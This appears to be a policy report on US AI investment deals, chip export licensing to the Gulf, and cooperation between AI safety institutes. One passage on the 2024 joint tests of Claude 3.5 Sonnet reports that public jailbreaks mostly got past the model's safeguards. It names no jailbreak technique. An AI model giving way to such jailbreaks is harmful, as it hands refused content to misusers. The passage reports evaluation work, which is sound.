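| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its UK business, to 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres for businesses |
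| Scale AI | £39 million | Larger European headquarters and staff |

Much of this total is not for new data centres. Microsoft earmarked about half its investment, £11 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK. Google's £5 billion includes the work of Google DeepMind, which was already in London. The announcement credits the total to American firms, but it includes AI Pathfinder, a British company. However, the total leaves out earlier pledges by Oracle and Amazon, and £10 billion that Blackstone projected for a site in Northumberland.

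The governments did not put a monetary value on their own joint projects. A month after the signing, Narayan, the technology minister, said it was "too early to comment on their value", according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025).

The list also gives no sum for Stargate UK, the best-known project in the package. The government's announcement said the British firm Nscale would install up to 60,000 Nvidia chips for projects with OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's commitment was much weaker. Its *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider buying the use of them, with the potential to reach 31,000 later. At 2 kW each, 8,000 chips need only 16 MW of power.

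OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before a public listing, so British conditions may not be the whole explanation. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026).

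In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton supercomputer, a roughly £2 billion data centre that Nscale was building. The site was due to be switched on by the end of 2026, but grid officials had reportedly told Nscale not to expect electricity there until the 2030s. Nscale said it remained committed to the site and was looking for other sources of power. Microsoft's UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, said the company's £22 billion UK investment plan "will not change" and that Loughton was a small part of it, according to LBC's *Microsoft still committed to £22bn UK investment despite data centre withdrawal*.

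Microsoft gave up its flagship project without reducing its pledge. It could do this because the pledge is a total for 2025 to 2028, so outsiders cannot say that Microsoft has missed it until the period ends. Even then, they would need to know which operating costs the company counted.

The British government does not seem to be keeping such accounts. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether Narayan's department audits the private investments in its press announcements. Narayan replied that the £100 billion in question was what firms had pledged and that investment decisions were a matter for companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not mention an audit. When he was asked what due diligence had been done before a $2.5 billion plan by Nscale was announced, he said that such matters were for the lead private investor to confirm, according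 to Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026).

### Export promotion and the American AI Exports Program

The Technology Prosperity Deals also cover sales to other countries. The British deal includes a plan to promote exports of the full AI stack, from chips to models, and the Japanese and Korean deals have similar plans. The October 2026 deal with Finland, where Nokia is based, adds network equipment. MeriTalk reported that the two countries also intend to coordinate financing and customer support for installations in other countries. The Finnish deal commits no funds, so any financing has to come from existing public programmes.

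The main American initiative is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025). The order aims to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI. The Commerce Department set out how the program works in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which was open from April to June 2026.

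Companies form a consortium led by an American firm and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming. They name a target country or region but do not need to have a buyer yet. If the Commerce Secretary finds a package to be in the national interest, it is added to a menu that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get referrals to public lenders and priority in export licence reviews, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a sale.

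The money would come from several agencies. The executive order lists loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* names the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency among those that are to help arrange deals. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the US delegation added a Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI and a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to help install it, according to NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Each agency keeps its own lending rules, so this list of options does not determine who pays for a given data centre.

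An applicant must describe its privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they meet, disclose its members' ownership, and explain how it complies with export controls. The package does not have to include safety documentation, such as the results of safety evaluations, an account of a model's dangerous abilities, or a plan for responding if the model misbehaves after installation. A consortium could therefore sell a hospital group in Nairobi a model with excellent access controls but no evidence about whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

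The department's review criteria similarly cover the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. The national security criterion includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", so an official could ask how a model behaves but does not have to.

The largest American developers publish safety reports on their models anyway, and a foreign buyer can ask for more. This offers some assurance about the best-known models, but the programme also accepts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, if a qualifying American firm adapts and supports them and the original developer is not from a country of concern. Adapting a model can weaken the safeguards its developer tested, and the programme does not require anyone to test it again.

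### China's cooperation centres

China's published agreements with developing countries tend to set up joint institutions. On 5 July 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, signed an AI memorandum with Brazil's science ministry and a department of the presidential office. According to Lingua Sinica, the stated goals of the resulting China-Brazil AI application centre are to strengthen the foundations of AI development, provide open-source services, build industrial partnerships and train people.

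In February 2025 the regional government of Guangxi, a part of China that borders Vietnam, agreed with Laos to set up an AI innovation centre. Lingua Sinica calls this China's first such arrangement with a member of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. Guangxi plans similar centres in other ASEAN countries to help them develop "independent and controllable" models. The Laos centre implements a September 2024 Chinese plan to help developing countries with AI.

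Neither centre's published goals mention safety, model testing or incident reporting. These goals come from short summaries, so the memoranda may contain more. China discusses safety in documents addressed to the whole world, such as its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of AI risk. Its published plans for Brazil and Laos, like the American export programme, emphasise getting AI into use.

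The summaries also omit budgets, so the centres are hard to compare with a $30 billion data centre. A centre that trains engineers on Chinese open-source models could have considerable influence at a tiny fraction of that price, or it could do almost nothing.

### Influence and dependence

American officials defend the Gulf deals as a way to shape how other countries build AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote in May 2025 that the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", as The National reported. A country that buys American chips will often use them to host American cloud services. Its engineers learn American tools, and its ministries build services on American models. Companies subject to American law then set the rules on acceptable use, and switching suppliers is expensive.

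The UAE is the best evidence for this argument. Under American pressure, G42 removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments, and Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with an assurance agreement that both governments helped to shape. According to the UAE Embassy, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". The embassy is not a neutral source, but if its description is accurate, investment has already secured at least one binding promise about how AI is used.

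Since then Washington seems to have used its influence mainly to keep chips away from China. Days after the campus announcement, Senator Chuck Schumer and seven other Democrats asked for guardrails on human rights and on re-exports to Russia and China. The framework published with the campus announcement does not mention human rights. American influence also faces Chinese competition. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were both still in the UAE when the partnership began, and Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that many Chinese technology companies have "very compelling offerings".

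The features that give the supplier influence can also leave the buyer dependent. When the British deal was announced, the government's former data officer warned that Britain risked "laying the foundations of other countries' successful technologies", according to TechInformed's *US UK 31bn tech prosperity deal raises questions*. Kirkwood argues that the Starmer government based its hopes for AI-led growth largely on American investment. Britain has since seen how easily a company can change such plans, and that a government can change them too, as Washington did when it paused the technology deal.

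Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to this worry in New Delhi. He argued that a country is sovereign in AI if it owns the best technology available and uses it to serve its people, and that it should aim for strategic autonomy without trying to make everything itself. This argument has some merit, since few countries could build a competitive chip industry at any price. The US also offers to include partners' leading AI companies, which it calls national champions, in its export packages.

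The rules for these champions are restrictive, however. A foreign company cannot be the largest hardware supplier, or supply a proprietary model that Americans do not majority-own, except in a package for its home country. A British developer could sell such a model through the programme in Britain but not in Kenya. In a package for Kenya, a Finnish company could supply network equipment as a junior member but not be the largest hardware supplier. This fits awkwardly with the Finnish deal, in which the two governments plan to jointly support exports to other countries.

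China promises more independence through its centres, and open-source models make that promise partly credible. A Brazilian ministry that downloads a Chinese model can keep running it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate, whereas it could lose an American cloud service as soon as the provider withdrew it. An American open-weight model would offer the same advantage. Either way, the ministry would still need chips to run the model, and the US controls the export of many of the best ones.

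## Conditions on chip exports and protection against theft

An export licence, which is a government's permission to sell controlled goods abroad, can add enforceable terms to a technology partnership. The American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia contain few firm duties, but both countries want advanced American chips. A company that ships these chips without a required licence, or violates a licence's conditions, breaks American law.

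### How a licence creates obligations

The process starts with a framework between governments. The US-UAE framework of May 2025, for example, refers to American security standards without setting them out. The seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker, then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses chip exports. In its application, the seller states which chips it wants to ship, how many, who will receive them and who will use them. Other departments, including State and Defense, can review the application.

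BIS may refuse the application or approve it, with or without conditions. The seller must pass any conditions on to the buyer, and a wilful violation can lead to a prison sentence. This makes a licence condition much stronger than anything in the non-binding Technology Prosperity Deals.

Exported chips are subject to reporting and inspection after delivery. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to stop smugglers from exploiting the country's position as a trading hub, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that the UAE also has its own export control system for goods with both civilian and military uses, the only one in the Gulf.

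Finally, BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. This does little about chips already delivered, since the US government cannot easily retrieve them from Abu Dhabi. Refusing the next shipment is probably the stronger threat.

### The November 2025 authorisations

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42, the Abu Dhabi company building the campus, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The official limit is the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, so each company could presumably buy a different number of other chips with the same total computing power.

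Business Recorder valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, they would need 70 megawatts, just over a third of the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times its allotment. Robert Mogielnicki wondered in AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* whether Washington had kept the allotments small to preserve its leverage or had privately agreed to a longer schedule of exports.

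The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests officials were still settling some details when they announced the approvals.

The department did not publish the requirements. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called them a "vague mandate" and urged the department to make them public, so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what physical security, cybersecurity and protection against leaks to provide. Publishing them would also let outsiders check whether any of them concern AI safety. The phrase "security and reporting" most naturally refers to guarding chips and accounting for them, though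 it could also cover a duty to report dangerous model behaviour.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing security details could help thieves. But the Commerce Department can publish licence terms in outline. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) on certain chip exports to China, issued in the same month as Soliman's memo, requires exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient, that production for China will not divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. An independent US laboratory must also test the chip's performance, but this testing does not involve any AI model.

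### Licence-free chips for the UAE

The main later approval came in July 2026, when BIS kept the general licence requirement for advanced chips exported to the UAE but published a list of recipients who no longer need a licence.

The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, but that entry does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are also on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are on it only until 6 April 2027. To stay on after that, they must either "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define, or apply for approval.

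Other companies in the UAE can apply too. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decides each application individually within 30 days. The criteria include the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes this process as new and undefined. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still depends on licences.

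G42's entry on the list contains no security or reporting conditions for chips. BIS may have agreed some privately, and the conditions on G42's earlier licences presumably still apply to the chips shipped under them. But BIS usually sets terms when it grants a licence, and G42 no longer needs a new one for each sale. BIS's remaining leverage over G42 is the power to remove the company from the list and the expiry date in April.

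Washington has also used these approvals to secure investment in the US, a condition that appears to have little to do with guarding the chips. The UAE companies' access to chips depended on the country reaffirming that it would make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). In March 2026, the Commerce Department drafted similar rules for other countries, under which transfers of more than 200,000 chips would have depended on the recipient country agreeing to build AI data centres in the US, according to Kim in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*.

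### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its controlled American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules, staff procedures and technical controls for its data centres. G42 says these include restrictions on physical and electronic access, personnel screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the controlled equipment from other systems. The controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy measures.

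In February 2026 G42 also announced a "common operating picture", which is meant to show continuously where each chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. According to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026), the purpose was to ease an old American fear that China could obtain American technology through Gulf states. The article also reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

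G42 also intends to track computing work cryptographically, down to the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. This part of the plan comes closest to observing what the models do. It could show which customer ran which workload, when, and for how long, but not whether the model was summarising contracts or helping someone break into a bank. To learn that, G42 would also have to examine the content, which it has not said it will do.

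G42 runs the RTE and does the everyday checks itself. It says it developed the system under guidance from the American and Emirati governments, and TradeArabia describes the RTE as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. BIS has said it will monitor G42's compliance with the November 2025 conditions. In its announcement, G42 does not name an independent auditor or promise to publish inspection results, so the public has to rely on the company and two governments that want the project to succeed for information about compliance.

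### The first US-UAE working group

The working group promised in the 2025 framework held its first interagency meeting in Washington on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Helberg and the Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, chaired the meeting. Officials from the White House science office and the US departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury attended.

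According to the State Department's account, which the business newsletter UAE Preferred reproduced, both sides regard the RTE as "a gold-standard framework for managing sensitive technologies", and the American side acknowledged G42's progress in building it. The system was "already operational", but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. G42 was enhancing the RTE to match "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", so the two governments have evidently agreed on requirements, though they did not publish them.

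The United States called its commitments "ironclad", including continued Emirati access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The group's stated purpose is to align the two countries on export controls, investment screening and other technology protection. The officials planned more technical exchanges on these subjects and discussed ways to make licensing more predictable. The July rule later made it more predictable for the companies on its list.

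The account mentions neither safety evaluations nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American body that tests AI models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff could have attended. The group would be a convenient place to discuss testing because it already brings together the officials who control the chips and the company that houses them, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

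### Renting chips from a distance

A Chinese company that can rent chips over the internet does not need to smuggle them. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the data centre receiving them will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 2 percent of 35,000 GB300s by count, and each GB300 is considerably more powerful than an H100.

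Suppliers must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company, so a Shanghai developer cannot avoid it by hiring a firm in Dubai to rent the chips.

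The control still applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre that has served only European banks later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer, it needs authorisation for chips it already has, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This probably applies to G42 as well, because the July rule did not exempt listed companies from BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, which include the new control.

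The same rule requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. A country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

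### Protection clauses in other partnerships

Partnerships outside the Gulf also promise to protect technology, but in more general terms. The Japanese and Korean Technology Prosperity Deals promise stronger protections but leave the rules to each country's export law, and those laws do not always agree. Kim gives the example of a South Korean engineer who logs in to a data centre in the US. The American and Korean systems may classify this differently, and under Korean law it is open to dispute whether using the chips remotely counts as a transfer of technology. Officials could use the deals to agree on a common interpretation, but they are not required to.

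The Saudi memorandum of November 2025 gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House, as quoted by AGSI. Again, only the licence for Humain's chips is enforceable.

On 16 January 2026 the US and Israel launched a partnership on AI, research and critical technologies. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, lists research security first among the areas of cooperation, as the "protection of sensitive research technologies". The AI item covers machine learning for health care, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, as well as training programmes and shared research platforms, but not safety evaluation. The existing Joint Economic Development Group will steer the work. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and commits no money.

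Israel is to become a "secure Pax Silica node" under this partnership. Pax Silica began with a declaration that was also non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. It had 24 signatories by November 2026, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*.

Israel, Singapore and the UAE were among the ten signatories of the group's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, Anews reported. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines "sensitive technologies" broadly. They include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains, as well as the means of producing them. To qualify, a technology must also pose one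 of two dangers:

- Hostile actors who stole or acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- Its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic and national security.

The word "misuse" could cover some AI safety risks. A model is software, and someone who used one to attack a power grid would clearly be misusing it. But the signatories promise only to treat "safeguarding" these technologies as a shared endeavour. They do not commit to testing models, and the definition does not cover harm from a model that malfunctions while an authorised customer is using it properly.

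The declaration has no enforcement procedure. The governments resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five: innovation policy; AI adoption; supply chains; "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs; and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could take up model testing if its members wanted. According to The Tribune, the signatories also want a joint list of technologies that need more protection, which would give national export officials more precise guidance.

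Membership did not exempt the signatories from American export law. BIS released its remote-access rule on the day of the ceremony and listed Singapore in it among the five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The rule also disrupted Israeli chip designers. Companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips that these companies designed, unless BIS has already approved the designer individually, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

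### What the terms control

The published terms are detailed about hardware and customers, and nearly silent about models.

| Subject | Do the published terms control it? |
|---|---|
| Who receives the chips | Yes, through licences and the list of approved UAE recipients |
| Where the chips are | Yes, through inspections, with G42's location checks still planned |
| Who rents the computing power | Partly, above a threshold for companies from China and other restricted countries |
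| What the chips are used for | Only for certain forbidden purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
| Whether anyone tests a model before release | No |
| How a model behaves in use | No |

The fourth row needs some explanation, because American export law sometimes depends on what a model is for. In May 2025 BIS warned that foreign companies could face sanctions for training a model on behalf of a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. BIS can therefore distinguish between uses, but so far it has done so mainly to keep computing power from rival states.

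A British start-up with no Chinese owners or customers could therefore rent 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and train a dangerous model without breaking any of these published rules. Unpublished licence conditions might require more, but neither government has said they do.

### Adding safety conditions to chip exports

The US could use the same powers to require some safety work, much as it makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. For example, an approval might allow G42 to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers who have tested whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyber attacks, and have shared the results with CAISI. G42 might also have to report serious incidents and suspend any customer who refuses to investigate one.

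The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to give recipients access to chips and advanced models if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". Kim lists security and logging duties among its conditions, and limits on some kinds of model training outside allied countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models. Even this rule aimed chiefly to keep powerful AI away from hostile users. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

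More recent proposals would tighten the hardware controls. Hussain suggests trackers in chips, reports from the UAE after each shipment, and yearly import volumes that depend on compliance. Kim proposes licences that limit how much computing a customer may use over time, because an inspector who counts equipment cannot distinguish 100 chips running for two days from the same 100 running for six months. Safety terms could use either mechanism. For instance, a developer's cumulative use could trigger an evaluation, and the next year's import volume could depend on whether the evaluation took place.

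The legal basis is reasonably good for some conditions and doubtful for others. Congress gave BIS its powers to serve national security and foreign policy, so tests for help with weapons or cyber attacks are easy to justify, but tests for bad medical advice would be harder. BIS also has to be careful about regulating a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed wider powers. A condition that the buyer accepts to get the hardware is probably legally safer than a general duty on cloud companies.

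In the UAE's case, BIS created an additional problem by removing the licence requirement for recipients on its list, because it can no longer attach safety conditions to their licences. It could instead make testing a condition of staying on the list. The obvious opportunity is April 2027, when G42 and Core42 may have to apply for approval.

The practical difficulties seem greater than the legal ones. G42 owns the chips but usually does not build the models, so it would have to impose the requirement on its customers by contract. Many customers will not want a company with close ties to a foreign government to inspect their work. A developer could also train a model in Texas and send only the finished weights to Abu Dhabi, or do the risky part somewhere with weaker rules. Kim acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of risk, because data, model design and skilled staff also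 matter, and that officials struggle to track who uses how much of it after they grant a licence. Someone would also have to run the tests, judge the results and decide what counts as a failure.

Another objection is that Washington would require something of a customer in Abu Dhabi that federal law does not require of the same customer in Texas. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but export controls always treat foreign buyers differently, and the matching-investment terms already require the UAE to provide things no American buyer has to.

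The main objection to export conditions is that buyers would go elsewhere. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* warned that the UAE was interested in hedging between the US and China, and Soliman argues for clear, repeatable standards partly so that emerging markets choose American technology over Chinese. Each new condition adds delay, and chips lose value quickly. If a buyer switched to Chinese suppliers, the US would lose its influence over both safety and smuggling.

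For the Gulf, this objection seems rather weak. G42 has removed its Chinese hardware, screens its staff to satisfy Washington and has offered to track its chips continuously. A company willing to do all this seems very unlikely to give up the world's best chips because its largest customers had to share some test results, which several of them already publish. Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips would also be risky, since BIS has warned that using them "risks violating" American export rules.

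The objection is stronger for countries such as Brazil and Malaysia, whose companies now face a licence requirement without the UAE's special treatment. These countries have invested less in the American system, and China is offering them alternatives. A safety condition there would need to be cheap and quick to meet, perhaps no more than submitting an evaluation the developer had already carried out.

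## Cooperation on testing AI models

Governments assess what AI models can do mainly through agreements between their AI safety institutes. The published conditions on chip exports do not require any such assessment. Three of the Technology Prosperity Deals include a clause on these institutes, but its aims differ from those of the first institute agreement.

### The April 2024 agreement

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the first agreement on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. According to the UK government's summary, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the infrastructure and processes behind the tests. They also planned to research AI safety together, share information broadly and run at least one joint test. They would work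 with other governments on international standards for safety testing.

Some of these plans were more modest than they sound. The institutes promised to test a "publicly accessible model", which they could do without a developer's cooperation. They would share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. If a developer gave the British institute early access on condition that the results stay in Britain, the institute could not share them with its American counterpart.

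The two sides would also "explore" exchanging staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* dropped that qualification in its headline and promised "expert personnel exchanges". Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches and building sets of tests for models and agents, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

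### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes kept their promise in under eight months. They also exceeded it, because they tested models that the public could not yet use.

In June 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed its findings to the American institute under the new agreement. That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version and gave Anthropic their findings before its release on 22 October. They published the findings on 19 November as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

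Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with others, including the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In many of the cyber tests, the model had to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
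| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |

In the third row, 100 percent is the largest improvement that humans had achieved, and the other rows give success rates. Claude was slightly behind the best reference model on the American cyber tests and ahead of it on the British ones, so either institute might have drawn too confident a conclusion from its own tests alone.

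In biology, human experts generally did better than every model tested, except at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Claude improved noticeably when the testers gave it specialised software. The institutes also tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. These worked in most cases, and the model gave answers it should have refused. The American institute noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models.

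On 18 December 2024 the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1. It covered cyber attack, biology, and software and AI development. On the same 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best reference model, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. Its performance was otherwise broadly similar to that of the reference models.

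Later models are far more capable, so these scores now matter mainly as a record of how the institutes worked. The tests were "joint" in that the institutes coordinated them and published together, but the institutes did not use a single common method. They compared each model with other models and set no score at which a model would count as dangerous. They also cautioned that their time and resources were limited. The institutes published both reports after the models were released, the second one thirteen days after OpenAI released o1.

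### The testing clauses in the Technology Prosperity Deals

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the new US commerce secretary, told CAISI to serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testing for dangerous abilities therefore remained part of CAISI's job under its new name.

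The governments reworded the institutes' tasks in the Technology Prosperity Deals that autumn. The table compares the 2024 agreement with the clauses in the British deal (White House text) and the Japanese deal (Cabinet Office of Japan text).

| Subject | US-UK, April 2024 | US-UK, September 2025 | US-Japan, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI safety | "Secure AI innovation" | AI innovation through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" |
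| Methods | Shared approach to evaluations | Best practices in metrology and standards for AI models | Best practices in metrology for AI and industry standards |
| Joint testing | At least one exercise | None | None |
| Research | Technical research on AI safety | Understanding "the most advanced model capabilities" | Understanding advanced models and their uses in particular sectors |
| Staff exchange | "Explore" | "Exchanging talent" | None |
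| Information sharing | Across all the institutes' activities | Not in the clause | Not in the clause |
| Testing standards with other governments | Yes | Not in the clause | Not in the clause |

The British version made only the staff exchange firmer. It dropped the joint test and the general promise to share information. Neither omission cancelled anything, since the deal leaves earlier agreements in force and the institutes had already carried out two joint tests. But the governments chose not to promise another test or an annual one.

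The introduction to the British deal's AI section still mentions evaluation, saying that the two governments plan to use their expertise in metrology and evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". Testing whether a model can help to attack a power station counts as metrology, so the institutes have ample room to continue such work. They could also satisfy the clause with other work, such as helping a hospital measure how often a model misreads X-rays, which would not reveal whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

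The Japanese clause moves further from the 2024 agreement. It is about "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute, a phrase that the British text lacks. The new focus is innovation, and the institutes are to study models and their applications "to drive continued AI adoption". An official who wanted to test whether a model deceives its users could justify the test by arguing that people will not adopt a model they distrust, but the 2024 agreement would not have required that argument.

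The White House says the South Korean deal includes a similar "refocusing" of the partnership with the Korea AI Safety Institute on "metrology and standards innovation". Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also lists safety standards among the deal's plans, so the Korean deal may give safety somewhat more attention than the Japanese one. Neither summary mentions a joint test.

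### Sweden and Finland

The Swedish deal of May 2026 has no clause on testing AI models and names no institute. In the White House's text, "secure AI innovation" refers to joint research on AI for manufacturing, materials and industrial automation. The testbeds in the manufacturing section are for trying out digital tools in production. In the British deal, the same phrase describes the shared mission of two institutes that test models, so the phrase alone does not show that a government has promised any testing.

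Finland's October 2026 deal probably has no clause on testing institutes either. MeriTalk's *US, Finland Sign Technology, Critical Minerals Agreements* lists the deal's subjects in some detail, from quantum algorithms to Arctic satellite coverage, but doesn't mention model testing, which a list that detailed would probably have included.

Both countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. This may explain why CAISI had no obvious national partner. The governments could still have planned to exchange test methods, as Norway, which had no body called a safety institute, later did with Britain.

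### The agreements of 2026

While the American deals were giving less space to testing, other governments were signing new agreements about it. The memorandum between Australia and Canada came first, in March 2026, and four more texts followed.

| Agreement | Firmer promises | Tentative promises | Deadline or finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Australia, 25 May | Share information on capabilities; develop best practice for testing | "Open the door to" staff exchanges | None announced |
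| Canada-South Korea, 8 July | Exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations; consult regularly | "Explore" developing tools and methods | None announced |
| UK-Canada, 13 October | Hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods | "Exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | None announced |
| UK-Norway, 12 November | None | "Committed to explore" sharing practice on testing | None |

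The Norwegian row looks weaker partly because it comes from the full text, while most of the firmer wording comes from press announcements.

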